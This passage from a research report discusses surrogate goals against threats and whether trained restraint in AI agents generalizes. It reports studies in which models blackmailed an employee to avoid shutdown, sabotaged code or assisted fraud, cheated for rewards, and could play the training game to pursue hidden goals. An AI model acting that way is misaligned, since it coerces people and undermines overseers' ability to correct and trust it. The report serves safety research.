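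If later training made the agent more resistant to default threats, its responses to surrogate threats would have to change by the same amount. The three-step method would make this change automatically as long as its final step used the updated model, but a fine-tuned model might need to be trained again.

The comparison gets harder when the agent can do more than give in or refuse. A business threatened with negative advertising could prepare a positive campaign to limit the damage. If the threatener threatens to burn money instead, there is no damage to limit, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be. The agent might also write to the police, and it would have to describe the threat it actually received.

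Third parties cause a similar problem. A default threat against one company might also affect its supplier, while burning money would not. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, a single threat can put the same pressure on all of them only if it targets Alice's life. Baumann suggests that people with similar goals should choose similarly related surrogate goals, but admits that this would take a lot of coordination and that some people might do better by choosing a different goal from the one assigned to them.

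Some surrogate threats may have no clear match. The agent has to work out what the threatener would have done with the same money, and the threatener might have had several options that harmed the target by different amounts. For such cases, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. This would work with any set of responses, but the results would depend on those agents' skill.

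### What the threatener knows and the target doesn't

The matched threats in the experiment had stated costs. In practice, a threatener may know things about its costs that the target doesn't, such as how its allies would react if it carried out a default threat. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the target may then think the surrogate goal is the better one to threaten, while the threatener still prefers to threaten the original.

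Alice can respond by making the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten. The smallest advantage would be enough if both sides knew all the costs, but otherwise she needs a larger margin, which weakens her bargaining position.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models the exchange by assuming that the two sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution. If the threat is fully credible, the target hands over half the difference between what it and the threatener would each lose from the threat being carried out. If those losses are 20 and 2, the target hands over 9. If the threatener would lose only 1 by carrying out the surrogate threat, the target hands over 9.5, so the amount rises by half the reduction in the threatener's loss.

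Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out the default threat and θ_S its payoff from carrying out the surrogate threat. It chooses the surrogate threat when θ_S is greater than θ_O. If *T* is the harm from an executed default threat and *p* is the chance of execution, then for a fully credible threat

average gain to the target = *p* × *T* × P(θ_S > θ_O)

average bargaining loss = ½ × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)]

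In Baumann's example, both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat is better for the threatener by μ on average. The table applies his formulas to a harm of 20 and a one in ten chance that the threat is carried out.

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (μ) | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Gain to the target | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
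|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.52 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.84 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The middle setting is the best of the three. Making the surrogate goal even more attractive would deflect more threats, but the target would lose more than it gained from the change. If the harm were 5 instead of 20, the target would lose on average in all three rows. Baumann concludes that the loss can't be made arbitrarily small while the threatener remains likely to choose the surrogate goal, although accepting the loss can still benefit the target when executed threats would be very harmful.

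Uncertainty can stop a surrogate goal from deflecting threats even when neither side is hiding anything. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a threatener that isn't sure how vulnerable the surrogate goal is. Suppose it values a threat against a goal of vulnerability *x* at 1 − 1/*x*, so very weak threats are bad for it and very strong ones add little. It knows the original goal's vulnerability is 4, so a threat against that goal is worth 0.75. It thinks the surrogate goal's vulnerability is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The average is 5, but the expected value of threatening the surrogate goal is only about 0.69, so the threatener still targets the original goal.

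To change the threatener's mind, the target would have to raise the two possible values above 2.5 and 10, for an average above 6.25. The surrogate goal would then be over 50 per cent more vulnerable than the original. Reducing the threatener's uncertainty would be a smaller sacrifice, but Baumann thinks a target can probably influence the average more easily than the spread. He doesn't claim that real threateners have these preferences, and under some others, uncertainty makes the surrogate goal more attractive.

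The best value of *k* depends on what threateners know and how they feel about risk. The agent or its developer has to estimate both, so the developer can't find the right *k* by testing its own agent.

### Making the goal believable

Threateners act on what they believe about the agent. If Bob thinks Alice's concern about spheres is a trick, he will threaten her life, as he would have anyway. Baumann points out that this leaves Alice no worse off, since she still cares about survival and can respond normally. But she gets no benefit from the change.

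People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Someone who looks both ways before crossing a road, for example, gives evidence that she wants to live. A well-designed surrogate goal produces no such evidence, because the agent isn't supposed to act on it until a threat arrives. Baumann points out that an agent could spend some resources on its surrogate goal to prove that it cares, but that would defeat part of the purpose.

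AI systems may have better ways to make a surrogate goal credible. A threatener might be able to simulate the agent accurately, or the developer could build the agent so that outsiders can inspect its goals. A counterpart could read the three prompts in the three-step method much more easily than it could interpret a fine-tuned network, though it would still need proof that the agent used them. The three-step method, which has the fewest side effects, may therefore also be the easiest to make credible.

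Alice should also announce the change before making it. Once she really minds the sphere, she has a reason to hide that, because nobody will threaten to create a sphere if they don't know she cares. Building an agent with the goal from the start would avoid this problem.

The language-model experiment didn't test any of this. The researchers wrote the threats themselves, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe the agent or which threat to make. The results show that a model can respond to two threats in nearly the same way, but not that real threateners would switch from one to the other.

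### Timing and the temptation to get tougher

A 2021 report by Vojta Kovarik formalises objections to surrogate goals. The most serious objection is that a principal has less reason to concede once conflict does it less harm, which also applied to the milder outcome in the asset example. If the principal secretly tells its agent to refuse every threat, it loses nothing instead of 5 on average, because the threatener only burns its own money. A threatener that expects this will go back to default threats, and an agent told to refuse everything will then expose its principal to the full harm of 20.

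One reply is that properly adopting a surrogate goal includes committing not to do this. The agent works out how it would respond if only default threats existed, then responds to surrogate threats the same way. But it may be very hard to know, and harder to prove, what a principal would have chosen in a world without surrogate goals.

Another reply is to hand all later decisions to an agent that has the surrogate goal. If the agent itself counts the burning of 2 as a loss of 20, it has no reason to become tougher when threateners switch to burning money. DiGiovanni wants to investigate whether counterparts could then check that the agent's goals had changed, without having to verify what it would have done otherwise.

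The timing of adoption therefore matters. DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands has a stake in the threats they may provoke. Otherwise, the demands can be set too high by somebody who expects to lose nothing from threats against the surrogate goal. Baumann gives another reason to adopt the goal early. Threateners might punish a target that later adopts tougher defences, such as a commitment never to give in. If the target already has a surrogate goal, the punishment may fall on that goal instead.

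Early adoption of a surrogate goal is hard to arrange. Throughout training, developers make decisions about how their agents bargain, and a rule against changing an AI's values could prevent the AI from adopting the goal later.

Competition could make agents tougher even if nobody intends it. Suppose many principals have agents with surrogate goals, and most threateners have switched to threatening to burn money. Agents that refuse every threat then do better than agents that concede half the time, so principals will tend to keep and copy the tougher ones. Defenders reply that threateners could learn which principals still concede at the old rate and make surrogate threats only to them. Those principals would lose 5 on average, compared with 15 for a principal that conceded equally often to default threats. This works only if threateners can observe how tough an agent is, as well as whether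 it has a surrogate goal.

Agents might also waste resources protecting the surrogate goal, for example by campaigning for a ban on burning money. A dormant goal should prevent this, since the agent would care about burning money only when it was part of a threat. This reply has some support. In tests without threats, the three-step method, which responds only to threats, changed the models' choices less than fine-tuning did.

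If surrogate goals work, why don't people already use them? One answer is that people find it hard to make credible commitments about what they care about. Another is that they may do something similar without noticing. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to flag burning could be seen as a surrogate for concern about a country's success, though he calls this debatable and presumably not deliberate.

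### Will the agent keep the goal?

Another objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. Once Alice really hates platinum spheres, threats to create them are bad by her new standards. She could deflect these threats by adopting a second surrogate goal, or remove her dislike of spheres so that nobody had a reason to make one.

Baumann answers that Alice could commit to keeping her new values, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake. He admits that it isn't clear how, and that banning all changes to her values might prevent other useful ones. An updateless agent may not need the commitment, because it can keep its original values and still follow the plan of treating threats to the sphere as serious.

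A commenter on Baumann's post proposed making the surrogate goal to prevent something that sometimes happens without any threat and is easy to prevent. The agent would then have a reason to keep the goal, because removing it would mean accepting events the agent currently considers bad. But the agent would also have to use some resources to prevent those events, so the goal would interfere more with its other goals than the platinum sphere, which was attractive because it interfered so little.

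### The simplest checkable version

The simplest version applies concession equivalence to one fixed surrogate goal, which is to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. The developer writes pairs of scenarios, one with a default threat and one with a threat to burn money. Both threats cost the threatener the same amount, and the agent can only give in or refuse. For each pair, the agent should give in to the threat to burn money as often as the original model gives in to the default threat, within a few percentage points. Its responses to default threats should stay the same, and it shouldn't give in to pointless threats more often than before.

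A grader can check all of this by counting answers, without deciding what settlement would be fair or what the threatener wanted. It needs many answers to each scenario and should leave out scenarios where the original model always gives in or always refuses. The agent has to recognise a threat to burn money and connect it with the default threat, but it doesn't have to predict what the threatener will do. Developers can produce many of these scenarios, as long as people check them.

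Passing the test doesn't show that the agent cares about burnt money or would keep the goal if it could change its own values, or that anyone else would believe it had the goal. The test also doesn't cover threateners with hidden costs, threats that affect third parties, or situations where the agent can negotiate, retaliate or call for help. A principal could pass the test and then give its agent tougher instructions, and the grader would find out only by rerunning the test on the deployed agent.

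## Whether trained restraint carries over to new situations

A developer can check each of the five simplest rules in a training game, but the most damaging conflicts will probably happen outside those games, with higher stakes and unfamiliar counterparts. A rule that an agent follows only in its training games would do little to prevent them. The most direct evidence on whether restraint carries over comes from experiments in which researchers trained models not to blackmail and then tested them in scenarios unlike some of the training examples.

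### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the AI industry sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, an AI whose goal is to serve American interests reads emails showing that Kyle, the employee about to shut it down, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. This is a clear example of a threat, because exposing the affair would do nothing for the AI except put pressure on Kyle.

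Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They used three "honeypots", tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate at which the model took these opportunities.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
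|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being told to.

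The researchers kept only conversations in which the model resisted temptation, both with and without the added reasoning. A grader that checked only for threats would have given every conversation full marks, yet one set worked far better than the other. The number of conversations doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations in every set. A rule against explicit threats may therefore be good enough for testing an agent, but not for choosing its training examples.

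The researchers also tried using the model that scored answers in Anthropic's ordinary training to select conversations. This worked even less well than checking whether Claude had resisted temptation, probably because the scoring model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in these situations.

The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it, whereas in the honeypots Claude had to act. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot examples, and the model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The results depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misbehaviour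 rate was 19 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example of the shallow fix that Finnveden worried fine-tuning might produce. Anthropic trained it directly on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those honeypots. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

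These results may not extend to every kind of threat. Exploiting Kyle's affair is obviously wrong, but a threat to spend $100 on useless negative advertising looks more like ordinary business. A model could learn that blackmail is unethical without recognising that the advertising threat is similar. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 tests, describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers, none of which a test for blackmail would detect.

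### Changing what models read about AI

A model's expectations about AI may affect how it behaves in situations its safety training doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. In a version of the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

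The researchers therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

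Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of the same idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They built language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that differed only in what their training text said about AI. Some models' training text included synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one good option and one tempting bad one.

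| Text about AI | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing discussion of AI. In many of the added documents, an AI considers the bad option and explains why it rejects it, so this result, like Anthropic's, may depend partly on giving reasons. The good examples still helped after the models were further trained as chat assistants. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

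But these small models only had to choose between two written options. OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on the same kind of documents, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents still improved answers to multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the earlier study. In tests where the models acted as agents, those trained on documents about good AIs, bad AIs or neither did about equally well on average.

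Blackmail was a partial exception. Reading about good AIs reduced it more, but reading about bad AIs also reduced it compared with reading about neither. OpenAI suggests the documents may have helped by making the model more aware of alignment in general, rather than by teaching it what to do in particular scenarios.

OpenAI's results give less reason than Anthropic's to expect the effects to last. One likely explanation is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Early training on documents may help only if later training supports it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents didn't protect models from becoming misaligned after they learned to cheat for rewards. In one of its tests, a model had the chance to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system.

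### Rules that models read about but never practised

Documents would be an easy way to teach a model about safe Pareto improvements or surrogate goals, since a developer could explain both ideas at length without building training games. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow rules they have mostly just read about.

One experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can follow a charter of seven rules, none of which mentions cost, or it can pick the cheapest crew. Some models were first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. All the models were then trained on examples of correct assignments, which demonstrated only five of the seven rules.

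The models learned those five rules fully, whether or not they had read about the charter. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had read about them and 19 per cent if it hadn't. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. These gains came partly from worked examples in the documents. They were smaller when the researchers replaced the examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

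In another test, models read about a fictional version of the programming language Python and were then trained on examples that used only half of its new rules. They followed the other half less often as this training went on.

A developer who forbids explicit threats but allows valid legal claims should therefore probably demonstrate the exception as well as write it down. This is manageable for a few exceptions, but harder for a disposition such as open-minded updatelessness, which is supposed to guide an agent when it thinks of something it had not considered before.

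### Training games in which restraint costs nothing

A training example can also fit two different motives. Baines and colleagues created 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured under the charter was also the cheapest. After training on these, a model that had read about the charter still chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time when another crew was cheaper. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the correct choice was the cheapest crew and not the charter's. After this change, the model chose the charter's crew only 13 per cent of the time.

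Only 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, gave evidence about which motive the model should follow, so the result doesn't mean that they outweighed the other 98 per cent. Still, the model had read far more text in favour of the charter than against it, and this didn't prevent the reversal.

The same ambiguity can arise in training against threats. In the asset example, a threat loses money on average if the target concedes less than one time in six. An agent that makes no threats against such targets may have learned not to threaten, or it may only be maximising its payoff. If the grader misses profitable threats in a few games and so rewards them, the agent may learn to maximise its payoff everywhere. A developer should therefore include many games in which a threat would be profitable, and reward the agent for not making one.

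Restraint can also depend on how much the agent gives up by it. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost. Models trained on the ambiguous examples, or only on examples favouring the charter, followed the charter about as often however large the difference. Models trained with 2 per cent of examples favouring the cheapest crew abandoned the charter much more often as the difference grew. A developer could test an agent's restraint by raising the value of the asset. If the target concedes half the time, an agent that doesn't make a threat gives up 4 on average when the asset is worth 10, but 49 when it is worth 100.

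Asking the agent about its values may not reveal whether it will follow the charter. The model that usually followed the charter and the one that usually ignored it knew the rules about equally well, and both said they preferred following rules to making a profit.

The training method also affected the result. In a separate experiment with a newer Gemma model, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points when the model was then trained on sample answers, but by only 8 points when it was trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Some models that wrote out their reasoning quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. They ran most experiments only once and didn't use AI companies' own methods, which may work better.

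### Narrow training with broad effects

Trained behaviour sometimes spreads much further than a developer intends. In earlier research, models trained only to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that training a model on one bad habit may teach it to behave badly in general.

Mixing in good examples can hide this effect without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them harmless and 20 per cent fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

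The same pattern appeared with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training examples, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for a code-like format. Other models were trained first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They passed the standard tests but could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the code examples.

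A company might train a negotiating agent on records of past deals, a few of which include threats. The agent might behave well in standard tests, then make threats when a negotiation resembles one of the deals that included them. The company would need to test the agent in negotiations like those to find out whether it does this.

Training an agent not to carry out threats could also make it more coercive in general. To practise holding back after a refusal, the agent needs situations in which it has already made a threat. If the developer rewards everything the agent did in those episodes, the training will also encourage it to make threats. The developer could avoid this by writing the threat into the scenario and rewarding only what the agent does after the target refuses.

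Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to a model's training a small number of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and cheating. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved its behaviour in other areas. When later trained on bad medical advice, the model kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than one that had had no reinforcement learning. The researchers don't yet know how much of this resistance came from the beneficial traits rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

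This is encouraging for dispositions that resemble ordinary good conduct. A model that cares about other people's welfare has a reason not to threaten them, even in a situation its developer never thought of. An agent that is open to correction may be more willing to ask its principal before taking an irreversible step, which could help it delay binding commitments.

General kindness is less likely to produce a surrogate goal. An agent that cares about welfare has no obvious reason to hand over an asset to stop a threatener from burning its own money, because the burning hurts only the threatener. Teaching the agent to reason about the real harm could even make it less willing to concede. Safe Pareto improvements similarly require an agent to bargain as though conflict were still as damaging as before. Kindness might lead it to accept a less destructive outcome, but not to bargain this way.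 Developers probably have to teach these unusual behaviours directly rather than rely on generally better character.

### Shaping a misaligned AI's final goals

Most of these experiments aimed to make models behave well overall. Macé and colleagues ask what developers could still influence if that fails. They focus on preferences, such as an absence of spite, because agents generally try to preserve what they care about, which should make preferences last longer than other parts of an agent's behaviour.

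Whether developers can shape these preferences depends partly on path dependence, meaning how much an AI's final goals depend on what it learned along the way. If path dependence is strong, Macé and colleagues expect training to go roughly as follows:

1. The AI starts with a collection of simple motives that help it earn rewards, such as wanting to harm other agents in certain circumstances.
2. At some point, some of these motives combine into a fairly coherent goal.
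3. The AI starts playing the training game in order to pursue this goal after deployment.

Developers have to influence the AI before the last stage. This can work only if they can predict which early motives a training method will produce and how those motives will affect the final goal. Macé and colleagues would give up on this approach if, for example, research showed that motives to harm other agents never survive into an AI's final goal.

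Some recent results suggest that even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. In the study by Tice and colleagues, models first trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices after chat training than models first trained only on ordinary text. On one of OpenAI's tests, training on text about bad AIs led to better behaviour than training on text about good ones. Neither study tested models with settled goals of their own, so these results are only analogies to the process Macé and colleagues describe.

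If path dependence is weak, the order of training hardly matters. The AI's final goal depends instead on which behaviour earns the most reward overall and which kinds of solution neural networks tend to learn. Developers can still make spite less likely by cutting back on contests that reward harming an opponent. But this works only if networks don't tend towards deceptive goals that also earn high rewards, and if the goal the AI learns carries over to new situations as the developers intended.

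Limited evidence suggests that developers may not need to give models examples of good AIs from the start of training. Tice and colleagues gave some models these examples throughout their initial training and others only in the last 1 per cent. After chat training, the first group chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time and the second group 15.2 per cent. The difference is small, but the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs and check how much such figures vary by chance.

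Developers can hope to train an AI without spite whether path dependence is strong or weak, because they can avoid rewarding harm throughout training. A surrogate goal would be harder to instil early, because the AI must first understand threats.

Redwood Research's recent *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that developers try to choose which bad motive an AI acquires. Before reinforcement learning, they would give a model a mild wish to score well on its current task. If faulty rewards then teach it to cheat, they may strengthen this wish instead of a desire for power. After deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does, leaving it with no reason to cheat. Redwood Research had not yet reported any results and wasn't sure that the model's good motives would survive alongside the new one.

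### Direct evidence for two of the five dispositions

Training experiments have directly tested parts of two dispositions. For the other three, the evidence comes from training models to do something else.

| Disposition | Direct evidence from training | Closest analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Not making threats | Training against blackmail | Training for honesty and concern for others |
| Not carrying out threats | None | Training against blackmail |
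| Delaying binding commitments | None | Training for openness to correction |
| Accepting safe Pareto improvements | None | Training on written rules, some of them never demonstrated |
| Adopting surrogate goals | Matching responses to default threats and threats to burn money | Training on written rules, some of them never demonstrated |

The blackmail experiments measured how often a model blackmailed someone. This is direct evidence about making threats, but it doesn't show whether the model would carry out a threat if the person refused.

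*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* shows that fine-tuning can produce the desired responses, but its training and test scenarios were too similar to test whether those responses carry over to very different situations.

Developers could test the remaining dispositions by leaving some rules or situations out of training, as Baines and colleagues did with two of the charter's rules. For example, they could train an agent to get approval before signing contracts and posting collateral, then see whether it also asks for approval before giving a successor fixed instructions. For safe Pareto improvements, they could train the agent on games about money and test it on disputes over computing power, where it has to work out the payoffs itself.

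In his project list for Forethought, Finnveden suggests also varying whether the model is asked what is right, asked for advice, or put in a position to act. Anthropic's results show that training on advice can improve a model's actions, at least for blackmail. Finnveden also proposes testing whether models try to keep a surrogate goal when they modify themselves or design their successors.
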